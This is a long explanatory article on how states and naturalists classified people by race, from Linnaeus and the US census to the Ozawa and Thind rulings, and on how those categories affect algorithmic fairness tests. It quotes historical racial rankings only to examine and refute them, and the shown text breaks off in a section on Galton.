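# Racial classification by states and eugenicists, and its bearing on algorithmic fairness

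## Racial categories and the fairness tests that use them

A racial category is a label in a fixed list that an institution uses to sort people by race, such as "White", "Asian" or "Black or African American" on the US census form. Governments drew up most of the lists in use today. They created some lists to count their populations, some to enforce segregation or control immigration, and some, later, to enforce civil rights law.

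In recent years, researchers have also used the same lists of racial categories to test software for fairness. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use software to score or sort people, and researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether it treats some groups worse than others. Most of their tests compare groups. When the groups are racial, the researchers usually take the categories from a government form or from a file that copies one. The law also encourages the use of these categories, because race is a protected attribute in the United States and many other countries, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The result of a racial fairness test therefore depends on both the software's decisions and how somebody classified the people by race.

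### Four ways to record a person's race

Recording race in a dataset requires a procedure for turning the concept into a value. Social scientists call this operationalization. Four procedures are common, and they can assign different values to the same person.

Ascribed race is the race that someone else records for a person. US census interviewers recorded race this way until 1960, when the census began asking people to classify themselves. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) treats this change as a redefinition of what the census measures. Some police officers still ascribe race, as do the annotators who label photographs for image datasets. Funeral directors also ascribe race when they fill in the race item on US death certificates. They are supposed to ask the next of kin, but some just look at the body.

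Self-identified race is the race people report for themselves, and self-identification is now the preferred method of collecting race in US federal data. The term is slightly misleading, because people choose from options an agency wrote, and on a census form one person usually answers for the whole household.

Inferred race is a race, or a probability for each race, that someone computes from other data. If 70% of the people with a certain surname call themselves Hispanic, an analyst may give each person with that surname a 0.7 probability of being Hispanic. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes how Facebook sorted US users into African American, Hispanic and Asian American "ethnic affinity" groups based on the pages and posts they engaged with, and how advertisers could use the groups to exclude people from housing ads. Facebook's defence was that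 affinity is different from race. Statistical agencies also infer race, by a simpler method. When a death record has no usable race entry, the US vital statistics system copies the entry from the record before it.

The last procedure assigns race by ancestry under a legal rule, regardless of how the person looks or identifies. Under the one-drop rule, any known African ancestry made a person Black. Many tribes still make membership conditional on blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that officials count as Native American.

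*Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, an article from the population health association IAPHS, includes the sociologist Wendy Roth's example of Salvador, a Puerto Rican man. Salvador believes that Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks White, because none of the options fits him and in Puerto Rico he could think of himself as closer to White than to Black. Neither classification is a mistake, since "race" can refer to different things. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth (2016) argues that the word covers several correlated variables, including the race people feel they are, the box they tick and the race others see, and that the choice among them can change how much inequality a study finds.

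The race on a person's death certificate can differ from the race they reported while alive. Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016), in *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates*, matched the certificates of people who died between 1999 and 2011 to their earlier answers in government surveys. The two records agreed almost perfectly for people who had called themselves White or Black. They agreed only about half the time for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and most of those whose records disagreed were listed as White on the certificate. For every 100 certificates marked American Indian or Alaska Native, there were 140 people who had described themselves that way in the surveys. The figure was 117 in counties on or next to tribal land and 179 elsewhere, which suggests that funeral directors identify American Indians and Alaska Natives more accurately where they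 see them more often.

A racial group's death rate is its deaths divided by its population. Someone else usually assigns the race in death records, while people identify their own race in population counts. As recorded, the age-adjusted death rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives was 84% of the White rate. After Arias and colleagues corrected for this mismatch, it was 116%. The group looked healthier than White Americans before the correction and sicker after it, although the deaths were the same.

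Self-identified race also changes, though less. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that 6.1% of respondents, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in the 2010 census than in the 2000 one, and that only 40% of those who reported several races in 2000 did so again in a follow-up survey. *Ethnoracial Transformations* (Anders, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) linked the 2010 census answers of about 22.9 million people to later survey answers. Even people who filled in both forms in 2010 sometimes gave different answers, so part of the change must come from the forms and the setting rather than from people changing their minds.

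Agencies then have to code what people write, and the coding can affect the counts as much as the answers do. The number of people whom the Census Bureau classified as multiracial rose 276% between 2010 and 2020. The Independent reported in January 2025 that two Princeton sociologists attributed most of the rise to a change in how officials classified responses. The Bureau replied that millions more people had given multiple answers. Both explanations can be true, and the dispute is over how much of the rise each accounts for.

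Hanna and colleagues suggest choosing the measure of race for a fairness test according to the process under study. A landlord who turns people away at the door acts on what he sees, so ascribed race is the better measure there, while self-identified race suits questions about voting or identity. They do not dismiss short lists of racial categories, and they cite a comparison by the sociologists Howell and Emerson in which a five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives did. In practice, testers can seldom choose the measure and must use whatever racial data they have.

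### Three measures of group fairness

Group fairness tests compare a system's decisions or errors between groups. The measures below use four variables for each person. A is the group, taken from the race column. D is the decision, 1 if the system selects the person and 0 if not. Y is the outcome the system is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, coded 1 or 0. R is the system's score, a number between 0 and 1. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of people in group a whom the system selects.

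The **selection-rate ratio** of group a divides its selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

ratio(a) = P(D = 1 | A = a) / max over all groups b of P(D = 1 | A = b)

A ratio of 1 means that the group is selected at the same rate as the group with the highest selection rate. Testers often compare the ratio with a threshold of 0.80, which comes from US employment discrimination enforcement in the 1970s. The ratio ignores qualifications, so an employer could meet the threshold by selecting carefully in one group and at random in another.

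**Equal error rates** bring in the outcome. For any two groups a and b, the test requires

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The first line compares false positives, such as defendants whom a system flags as dangerous but who commit no crime. The second compares false negatives, such as good borrowers whom a bank turns down. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, keeps only the second line.

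**Calibration** concerns the meaning of a score. For every score r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have Y = 1. When the share of people with Y = 1 differs between groups, a single cut-off on a calibrated score will generally produce unequal error rates, unless the score predicts perfectly. Much of the early argument in the field was about whether to give up calibration or equal error rates.

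Every formula here conditions on A, the group. Without a group column, the data yield only one overall selection rate, one pair of error rates and one calibration curve, with no groups to compare. The test needs race even when the software does not use it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, did not take race as an input, but the news organization ProPublica could compare its errors on Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, because the sheriff's office had a race entry for each of them. Nobody outside that office seems to know how staff made the entries; Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not. Benthall and Haynes complain that the field has closely studied how its formulas relate to each other but given little attention to how anyone assigns A.

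### One set of decisions, two lists

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants. It selects 300 of the 600 White applicants of European descent, 60 of the 200 Middle Eastern applicants, and 74 of the 200 Black applicants. An auditor computes selection-rate ratios twice, first counting Middle Eastern applicants as White and then putting them in their own category.

| List | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio |
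|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern people counted as White | White | 800 | 360 | 45% | 1.00 |
| | Black | 200 | 74 | 37% | 0.82 |
| Middle Eastern people counted separately | White | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| | Black | 200 | 74 | 37% | 0.74 |
| | Middle Eastern | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |

The employer clears the 0.80 threshold with the first list but misses it for two groups with the second, although no decision has changed. Unsurprisingly, the Middle Eastern shortfall appears only when that group is counted separately. The change in the Black result is less expected, because Black applicants still have 74 successes out of 200. Their ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.74 because the comparison group has changed. Including a low-rate group in the comparison group lowers the comparison rate, which raises every other group's ratio.

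The first list is roughly the one the US government used for decades, until a 2024 revision of the federal standard added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The 2020 census form listed Lebanese and Egyptian among its examples of White. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) explains that staff chose the examples to represent the largest population groups within each category of the 1997 federal standard.

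Calibration can fail in the same way. If 200 people in the merged White group have a score of 0.5 and 100 of them turn out to have Y = 1, the score is calibrated for the merged group. But if 150 of them are of European descent, with 84 positive outcomes, and 50 are Middle Eastern, with 16, the true rates are 56% and 32%, so the score is too low for the first group and much too high for the second.

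Finer lists are not always better, because each split leaves fewer people in each group. If the pool had contained 10 Middle Eastern applicants with 3 selected, the ratio would again be 0.60, but two more selections would have raised it to 1.00. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes the standard practice of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, because in small groups many of the results that cross the threshold are noise. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. In the 1,000-applicant example, the gaps under the second list are too large to be explained by noise. The selection rate for Black applicants is more than three standard errors below the rate for applicants of European descent. It is only about two standard errors below the rate for the merged White group, so the choice of list also affects the statistical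 test.

The right list depends on how people in a particular place sort each other, which arithmetic cannot determine. If the managers who made the selections saw Middle Eastern applicants as a separate group and treated them differently, the longer list is closer to what happened.

### Reification and social construction

Reification means treating a category that people made as if it were a natural, fixed property of those it sorts. This is easy to do with a dataset, where race sits in a column beside height and date of birth and the code handles all three alike. It does harm when people explain differences between groups. Someone who takes race for a natural kind will tend to attribute a gap in death rates to the bodies of the people in each group, when the cause may be housing, work or medical care. Hanna and colleagues draw this example from public health, where many researchers have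 moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. They add that the fairness formulas treat groups as interchangeable, so a gap between any two labels counts the same, whatever the history between them.

The philosopher Ian Hacking supplied much of the vocabulary for this discussion. He introduced the phrase "making up people" in a 1983 talk at Stanford and restated the idea in the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Unhappy people started to show the symptoms their doctors expected, and then stranger ones. The average number of personalities per patient rose from two or three to 17 within a decade, and the new cases in turn changed the diagnosis. Hacking calls this the looping effect, in which a classification changes the people it covers and the changed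 people force changes in the classification. Five things keep a loop going: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that apply it, the body of knowledge about it, and the experts who produce that knowledge.

He claims that having multiple personalities "was not a way to be a person" in 1955, but that it was by 1985. By then, people could understand themselves through the label, find others who shared it, and use it in dealing with employers and family. He thinks it is pointless to ask whether anyone in 1955 "really" had multiple personalities.

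Hacking's own cases in the essay are mostly medical, but race has all five elements, with census offices among the institutions and demographers among the experts. There is also evidence of a loop. In research by Saperstein and Penner that Hanna and colleagues summarize, survey respondents whose social position improved were more likely to shift toward a lighter racial category, and those who lost a job or went to prison were more likely to shift toward a darker one. Fairness formulas treat A as settled before the system makes its decision, but an arrest may have influenced the race recorded in the data that an auditor later uses to study arrests. The problem should be small in most files, since more than nine in ten people gave the same race in 2000 and 2010, but it will be worst for the groups whose members change categories most.

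The claim that race is socially constructed means that historical events, laws and power produced the categories, which could have been different. Such categories can still be real and stable. For Black and White Americans, the race reported in surveys almost always matches the race on death certificates. Benthall and Haynes offer an explanation that does not depend on a natural division. Government agencies, markets and social custom enforced the one-drop rule for so long that people of mixed ancestry came to apply it to themselves, so both records tend to follow the same rule.

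Racial categories still have real effects. Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle in which people assign each other to categories, the categories shape where they live and go to school, those places give them unequal chances, and the unequal results then seem to confirm the categories. A fairness test measures selection rates within that cycle. They see a dilemma for anyone who builds or audits the systems being tested, because using the categories helps to keep them in place, while refusing to use them leaves the inequality unchanged and impossible to measure.

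## Racial types in natural history and in the US census, 1735 to 1940

American racial categories come from European natural history and the US census. European naturalists sorted humanity into a few types, first by continent and skin colour and later by the skull. The US government began counting its residents by race in 1790, mainly because of slavery and the allocation of seats in Congress, and its early headings had no obvious link to the naturalists' types. Racial theory and government classification came together around 1850, when a theorist of racial types influenced the census questions, and again in the 1920s, when the Supreme Court had to decide which immigrants were white.

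### Linnaeus and Blumenbach

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published his classification of nature, *Systema naturae*, in 1735. He was the first naturalist to place humans in the animal kingdom, and he subdivided them as he did other species. He listed four human varieties, one for each continent Europeans then knew: white Europeans, reddish Americans, tawny Asians and black Africans.

Linnaeus's claims were weaker than later readers assumed. According to the Linnean Society's *Linnaeus and Race*, which traces the idea through his books and manuscripts, he apparently never used the word "race". To him, a "variety" was an unstable difference, and he thought skin colour was largely a product of climate. In a botanical book of 1737, he ridiculed anyone who would treat people with different hair, noses or complexions as separate species.

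In the tenth edition of *Systema Naturae* (1758), Linnaeus added posture, dress, character and politics to his description of each human variety, and assigned each one a temperament from the old medical doctrine of the four humours.

| Variety | Colour and temperament | Behaviour | Governed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americanus | Red, choleric | Unyielding, cheerful, free | Customary right |
| Europaeus | White, sanguine | Light, wise, inventive | Rites |
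| Asiaticus | Sallow, melancholic | Stern, haughty, greedy | Opinions |
| Africanus | Black, phlegmatic | Sly, sluggish, neglectful | Caprice |

Linnaeus's table of human varieties made little sense even by the standards of humoral medicine. The historian Staffan Müller-Wille points out that it gives white people the temperament of red blood and black people that of white phlegm. The order of the other varieties changed between editions, but Africans always came last, with the longest and most negative description. An English translation of 1792 presented the varieties as subspecies, and later authors did the same. This copying helped turn Linnaeus's tentative list into a list of fixed kinds.

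Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, a professor of medicine at Göttingen, supplied the names that American officials and judges would later argue over. His 1775 dissertation, *De generis humani varietate nativa*, divided humans into four races. He increased the number to five in 1781 and named them in 1795: Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay. *Prioritizing precision*, a set of guidelines for microbiome researchers, explains that his Caucasians included people in the parts of Asia and Africa nearest Europe, and that his Malays ranged from Polynesians to Aboriginal Australians. "Caucasian" came from the Caucasus, the home of a Georgian woman whose skull he especially admired.

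Scholars dispute whether Blumenbach meant to rank the five varieties. *Prioritizing precision* holds that he replaced a geographical order with a hierarchy of worth based on beauty. The University of Göttingen's *Blumenbach and the concept of race* says that he opposed racial discrimination and praised the beauty of Ethiopians too. It blames much of his reputation on Thomas Bendyshe, a believer in white supremacy whose English translation used "beauty" for several Latin words about the symmetry of skulls. Göttingen was Blumenbach's own university, but anyone can check the translation against the Latin. Blumenbach also warned that the human varieties shade into each other, which makes any list of five somewhat arbitrary, but most people who borrowed his list left out this warning.

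### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, had collected about a thousand human skulls by the time he died in 1851. He sorted them into Blumenbach's five groups and estimated brain size by filling each skull with white pepper seed and then measuring the seed's volume. In *Crania Americana* (1839), his averages were 87 cubic inches for Caucasians, 83 for Mongolians, 81 for Malays, 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans.

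Morton first measured the capacity of skulls by filling them with seed, but he found the readings unreliable because seed packs unevenly. He switched to lead shot and, after catching an assistant making mistakes, did the measuring himself. His 1849 averages, in cubic inches, were 92 for Caucasians, 85 for Malays, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould revived these figures in a 1978 article in *Science* and in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He argued that Morton had unconsciously skewed his results to fit his prejudices. His most original argument compared Morton's seed measurements with his shot measurements, which Gould accepted as accurate. If seed had merely given readings that were too low, the averages for all races should have risen by about the same amount when Morton switched to shot. Gould calculated that they rose by 5.4 cubic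 inches for Black skulls, 2.2 for Native American skulls and 1.8 for Caucasian ones. He imagined Morton unknowingly filling a large Black skull loosely, then packing seed into a small Caucasian one with his thumb. Gould also accused Morton of manipulating subgroups to get the averages he expected, and claimed that the races hardly differed when the averages were calculated fairly.

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, located and remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacities Morton had published. Only seven of Morton's measurements were badly wrong. His mistakes did not favour white skulls, since his three largest overestimates were for an Egyptian whom he classed as Negro, a Seminole and an African. They also found that Gould had raised the Native American average for 1839 from about 80 to 83.8 by leaving out 34 of the 144 skulls, and had reported a Caucasian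 average of 85 where the correct figure was 87. They concluded that Gould's analysis was probably a better example of bias than Morton's.

Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement was irrelevant because Gould had never doubted the shot measurements. His case depended on the gap between seed and shot, and remeasuring the skulls cannot recover the 1839 seed readings. This seems correct. Lewis and colleagues also argued that the measurements of individual Native American skulls had changed by anything from a rise of 12 cubic inches to a fall of 10, as one would expect from careless measuring. But Morton had published individual seed readings only for Native Americans, so the comparison that mattered most to Gould, between Black and white skulls, remained untested.

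Then Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, reported that Morton had handwritten seed readings in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Among skulls with both readings, the shot readings were higher by an average of 3.4 cubic inches for the 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 for the five African ones, the opposite of what Gould's theory predicts. Five of the 29 African skulls that Morton measured in 1839 are thin evidence, and Mitchell concedes that the missing readings could still support Gould. His likely explanation for Gould's result is that Morton had borrowed many of the 1839 skulls and never measured them again, so Gould was comparing a seed average for 29 African skulls with a shot average for 18.

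On the charge of biased measurement, Morton fares better than Gould, but his conclusions are still open to question. In 1836 the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann measured 248 skulls by filling them with millet seed and weighing the seed. Mitchell calculated averages from Tiedemann's tables and got 39.6 ounces for Caucasians and 37.2 for Africans, which is roughly Morton's ranking. Tiedemann compared the ranges instead, which were 28 to 57 ounces for Caucasians and 25 to 54 for Africans, and concluded from their almost complete overlap that the races did not differ in intellect. He also condemned the slave trade. Morton relied on averages and overlooked ranges. Neither man explained his choice of statistic.

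Both men also took the racial groups as given. Before Morton could average the "Ethiopian" skulls, someone had to decide which skulls belonged in that group, and accurate measurement could not correct a mistake in that decision. Morton's classification of an Egyptian Copt as "Negro" shows how much judgement the sorting required.

Morton's admirers in the South believed he had proved Black people inferior. Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism* quotes a Charleston medical journal that called him "our benefactor" for this after his death. In his last years he worked mostly on racial mixing, which he compared to crossing animal species. One of his followers took the issue of racial mixing to Congress.

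### Slavery and the early census

The US Constitution required a count of the population every ten years to divide seats in the House of Representatives, and any direct taxes, among the states. It counted each free person as one and each enslaved person as three-fifths, and left out "Indians not taxed", so officials had to separate free people from slaves. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) lists the headings of the first census, in 1790, as free white males, free white females, "all other free persons" and slaves. Every census since has recorded race, although a 2026 proposal would drop the question.

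The 1790 census counted about 3.17 million white people, 59,527 other free persons and 697,681 slaves. Three-fifths of Virginia's 292,627 slaves added about 175,600 people to the state population used to allocate seats in Congress, though none of the slaves could vote. The three-fifths formula gave no reason for a separate "white" heading, since free Black and free white people each counted as one person. The separation recorded a difference in standing that legislators took for granted. Free Black people remained in a residual category until 1820, when they got their own heading, "free colored persons".

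Census takers had little guidance in these years. Even in 1800, when they had a standard set of questions, they decided for themselves how to arrange the answers.

The 1840 census showed how counting by race could go wrong. It was the first to count "insane and idiots", with separate columns for white and "colored" people. According to the published totals, about one in 1,558 Black people in the slave states was insane or an "idiot", compared with roughly one in 150 in the free states and one in 14 in Maine. White rates were nearly the same in North and South. Defenders of slavery concluded that freedom drove Black people mad. In 1844 the secretary of state, John C. Calhoun, used the figures in a letter to the British minister to argue that slavery was good for the people it enslaved.

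Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts-born physician who studied insanity, first accepted the census figures on insanity among Black people and speculated in print about the causes. He then compared the number of insane Black people with the number of Black residents, town by town. The census listed insane Black people in several northern towns where it counted no Black residents. The 133 insane Black people it reported in Worcester, Massachusetts, were the white patients of the state asylum. For Massachusetts as a whole, the census counted 8,669 Black residents and listed 200 insane Black people, or one in 43. Without the Worcester patients, the rate would have been one in 129, and the tables contained other errors as well.

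The historian Patricia Cline Cohen later traced many of the mistakes to the form. Its columns were numerous and cramped, so a census taker could easily enter a senile white resident in a column for Black residents. The errors distorted the figures most in the North, where so few Black people lived that a handful of misplaced entries could multiply a town's rate. The American Statistical Association petitioned Congress for a correction in 1844. Calhoun replied that the errors must balance out, and the government let the figures stand.

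### Mulattoes, quadroons and octoroons

Beginning in 1850, census takers gave each free person a separate line, with a space for colour. They wrote B for black or M for mulatto, a term for people of mixed Black and white ancestry, and left the space empty for a white person. A separate form listed enslaved people under their owners' names, usually by number instead of name, and also had a column for colour.

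The census added "mulatto" because of a theory that Black and white people were different species, which Josiah Nott, an Alabama doctor and a disciple of Morton, had argued in 1843. On this view mulattoes were hybrids, less fertile and shorter-lived than either parent race, and would eventually die out. To get data, Nott proposed through Senator Joseph Underwood of Kentucky that the census record each enslaved person's degree of removal from the pure races and how many children each enslaved woman had borne. Other southern senators disliked the questions, and the Senate cut most of them but kept the distinction between black and mulatto.

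Officials went on treating the distinction as science. In 1870 the Census Office told its workers that "important scientific results" depended on getting it right, and defined mulattoes as people with any "perceptible trace" of African blood. The word "perceptible" made the classification depend on what the census taker could see. A stranger would classify a light-skinned person whose African ancestry did not show as white, but a neighbour who knew the family would classify the same person as mulatto.

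The 1890 rules were more detailed. They defined a "black" person as having at least three-fourths black blood, a "mulatto" three-eighths to five-eighths, a "quadroon" one-fourth, and an "octoroon" one-eighth "or any trace". One-eighth is equivalent to a single black great-grandparent. Census takers could not reliably determine such ancestry by sight, and many families who had come out of slavery had no records of it, so they had to guess from appearance or accept what somebody told them. The Census Office collected the figures because Congress had ordered them, then described them in its report as misleading and of little value.

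| Census | Instruction | Mulattoes recorded (with quadroons and octoroons in 1890) | Share of the Black population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Write M for mulatto | 406,000 | 11.2% |
| 1860 | The same | 588,000 | 13.2% |
| 1870 | Any perceptible trace of African blood | 584,000 | 12.0% |
| 1890 | Divide by eighths | 1,132,000 | 15.2% |
| 1900 | No mulatto entry | None | None |
| 1910 | Some proportion or perceptible trace | 2,051,000 | 20.9% |
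| 1920 | Some proportion of white blood | 1,661,000 | 15.9% |
| 1930 | Enter mulattoes as Negro | None | None |

The mulatto share was higher in 1910 than in 1850, contrary to Nott's theory. But these figures are unreliable evidence against him, because they may reflect the census takers more than the population. The number of people counted as mulatto fell by some 390,000 between 1910 and 1920, and no wave of deaths or emigration accounts for the drop. One explanation at the time was that the Census Bureau had hired more Black census takers in 1910, and that they noticed or acknowledged mixed ancestry more often than white ones did.

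Elsewhere on the form, officials added races as immigrants arrived. The 1870 census counted Chinese people across the country and reported 55 Japanese. The headings for Asians amounted to a list of nationalities, unlike Blumenbach's single Mongolian race.

### Courts decide who is white

In March 1790, Congress passed its first census law and its first naturalization law. Both used the phrase "free white", and under the naturalization law only a "free white person" could become a citizen. In 1870 Congress extended eligibility to people of African birth or descent. Any other immigrant had to convince a judge that he was white, and two cases from the early 1920s show how hard judges found it to define "white".

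Takao Ozawa, a Japanese immigrant, applied for citizenship in Hawaii in 1914. He had lived in the United States for twenty years, finished high school in Berkeley and studied for nearly three years at the University of California, and his family spoke English at home. The government did not dispute his fitness for citizenship. His lawyers argued that "white" had meant only "not black" in 1790, and that the main Japanese strains were Caucasian. *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* (2024) describes how Griffis, a leading American authority on Japan, had also spent decades insisting that the Japanese were white.

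In *Takao Ozawa v. United States* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ozawa. Justice George Sutherland wrote in the opinion that skin colour could not be the test because it varied too much within each race. Some Anglo-Saxons, he wrote, were darker than some members of "the brown or yellow races", so a colour test would give no practical line between races. He held that the legal test was race, and that "white person" meant someone of "what is popularly known as the Caucasian race". He allowed for debatable cases at the edges of that definition but put Ozawa entirely outside it. He said that numerous scientific authorities supported this conclusion and that he did not need to review them.

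Bhagat Singh Thind's case reached the same justices three months later. Thind was a Sikh from Punjab, though the Court called him a "high caste Hindu". A federal court in Oregon had made him a citizen, and the government was suing to cancel his certificate. His lawyers relied on the statement in *Ozawa* that white meant Caucasian. On that definition, they needed only to show that the people of northern India were Caucasian, and they could cite Blumenbach, Thomas Huxley and many ethnologists.

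In *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Thind too, and Sutherland again wrote for a unanimous bench. This time he rejected the scientists' classifications. He noted that Blumenbach counted five races while other authorities counted four or twenty-nine, and that "Caucasian" was a name of accidental origin that some writers stretched to cover Polynesians and Africans from the Horn. He quoted an encyclopaedia's statement that human varieties run together "by insensible degrees". The University of Pennsylvania's *Johann Friedrich Blumenbach* attributes nearly the same words to Blumenbach in 1775, so the Court was using Blumenbach's warning to defeat Thind's use of his categories. Sutherland concluded that the statute's words took their meaning from "the understanding of the common man", who could tell an Indian from a European at a glance.

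The reasoning in *Ozawa* is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Thind*. In *Ozawa* the Court rejected appearance as a test because it gave no clear line, and drew some support from science. In *Thind* it rejected science because scientists had not agreed on a line, and returned to appearance. Thind would have had a strong case if the Court had let ethnologists settle who was Caucasian. And if ordinary people's perception was reliable enough to exclude Thind, the Court did not need the word "Caucasian" to exclude Ozawa. The opinions also conflict on assimilation. Ozawa's English-speaking household counted for nothing, because only race mattered under the law. Three months later, Sutherland justified the ruling in *Thind* partly by claiming that the children of European immigrants soon lost the marks of their origin while the children of Indians would keep theirs.

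Formally, *Thind* only filled a gap left by *Ozawa*, which had described the Caucasian race as "popularly" known and left borderline cases for later. Several lower courts, however, had relied on ethnology to admit Indians to citizenship as white. In both opinions, Sutherland denied any suggestion of racial inferiority.

A decade before *Thind*, the Census Bureau had grouped Indians with nonwhite Asians in its 1910 tables because Americans did not think of them as white, though it admitted that ethnologists considered them Caucasian. After the rulings the government cancelled the citizenship of dozens of other Indian immigrants, and in 1924 Congress made ineligibility for citizenship a ground for exclusion in its new immigration quota law.

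### The 1930 rules

The Census Bureau set out its fullest racial rules in 1930. IPUMS, a historical data project at the University of Minnesota, transcribes the Bureau's instructions to enumerators, or census takers, in *1930 Census*. Enumerators chose from nine codes: white, Negro, Mexican, Indian, Chinese, Japanese, Filipino, Hindu and Korean. The Bureau also set an order of precedence for classifying people of mixed ancestry.

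| Parentage | What the enumerator wrote |
|---|---|
| White and Black | Negro |
| Black and Indian | Negro, unless Indian ancestry predominated and the community generally accepted the person as Indian |
| White and Indian | Indian, unless the Indian share was very small or the community regarded the person as white |
| White and any other nonwhite race | The race of the nonwhite parent |
| Two other nonwhite races | The father's race |

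Nearly all of these rules follow hypodescent, the practice of assigning mixed people to the lower-status group. Enumerators had to write "Negro" for a person of mixed white and Black ancestry "no matter how small the percentage of Negro blood", an official version of the one-drop rule.

The one-drop rule took shape in the census over sixty years. From 1870 the census did not count anyone with a perceptible trace of African ancestry as white, and in 1890 "any trace" was enough to exclude a person. But enumerators could still record mixed ancestry in those years and in 1910 and 1920. In 1930 the Census Bureau, which had come to consider its mulatto figures unreliable, removed that option and classified everyone with any African ancestry as Negro. States had meanwhile been writing similar definitions into law, as Virginia did in its racial registration act of 1924.

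The instructions do not define white. Enumerators wrote W when no other code applied. The Bureau told them to query any age ending in 0 or 5 and to find out whether a birthplace in the old Austrian empire was now in Czechoslovakia, but it did not tell them to ask anyone's race. In practice they looked at whoever opened the door, perhaps noted the street, and wrote down a code. The same person could be recorded as Indian in one county and white in the next if the neighbours saw them differently. As late as 1950, according to the instructions that IPUMS reproduces for that year, enumerators were to assume that relatives in a household shared the race of the person answering unless they learned otherwise, though they had to ask the race of lodgers and servants. This system lasted until people began classifying themselves in 1960.

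The counts of American Indians changed with the instructions to enumerators. The census found 244,437 in 1920, 332,397 in 1930 and 333,969 in 1940. Births alone cannot explain growth of 36% in one decade and half a percent in the next. In 1930 the Bureau made a special effort to find people of mixed Indian and white ancestry, and told enumerators to count most of them as Indian. The 1940 instructions, also on IPUMS, replaced the "very small" share with a threshold of one-fourth. They classified a person of mixed white and Indian ancestry as Indian if the person was enrolled on a reservation or agency roll, was at least one-fourth Indian, or was locally regarded as Indian.

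The Mexican category lasted one census. The Bureau explained that Mexican labourers were "of a racial mixture difficult to classify, though usually well recognized" where they lived. Enumerators wrote "Mex" for anyone born in Mexico, or with parents born there, who was not "definitely" white, Negro, Indian, Chinese or Japanese, and recorded 1,422,533 Mexicans. The Mexican government and Mexican American organizations protested, with good reason. A federal court in Texas had allowed a Mexican immigrant to naturalize in 1897, but after *Ozawa* and *Thind* an official finding that Mexicans were not white could have threatened Mexican immigrants' eligibility for citizenship.

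In 1940 the Census Bureau told enumerators to report Mexicans as white unless they were definitely Indian or of some other nonwhite race. To make the 1930 census comparable, it also reclassified as white everyone that census had counted as Mexican, which raised the 1930 white population from 108,864,207 to 110,286,740.

Enumerators applied the racial category "Mexican" inconsistently even in 1930, the one census that used it. *Counting the State*, a history of how federal officials counted Latinos between 1930 and 1970, describes enumerators across the country including and excluding different people under the same instructions. Duncan and Trejo (2025), in *Which Mexicans Are White?*, examined the complete 1930 returns and found that enumerators frequently gave US-born people of Mexican ancestry another race, usually white. Some of those entries followed the rules, since the category did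 not cover people whose parents were both born in the United States. But enumerators were also selective, and the people they moved out of the category tended to be better off.

A study of Mexican Americans that relies on the 1930 race column therefore misses a sizeable part of the group and makes the group look poorer than it was. A larger sample would not fix this, because the error depends on the outcome under study. If enumerators were more likely to see a prosperous family as white, part of the economic gap between the white and Mexican columns came from how they classified families.

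## Statistical methods developed to compare races, 1869 to 1949

By 1930, when census enumerators classified Americans by sight, statisticians had spent decades trying to compare races by calculation. The most relevant work here was by Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher in England, and Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis in India. Like Morton with his skulls, they usually started from racial groups that others had defined and tried to measure how far apart the groups were. Galton, Pearson and Fisher were also committed to eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by controlling who has children, which Galton named in 1883. Analysts still use several of the methods these four men developed, mostly on data unrelated to race.

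### Galton's regression, correlation and composite portraits

Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, tried to rank races by ability in his book *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He assumed that ability follows the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that astronomers used for errors of measurement, and divided the curve into equal grades. He estimated how many eminent men each race had produced relative to its population, and inferred its average ability from that. He put Africans about two grades below the English, and the ancient Athenians about two grades above them. He never measured anyone's ability, and his figures depended on who had become famous, which reflects slavery, colonial rule and the interests of European writers at least as much as talent.

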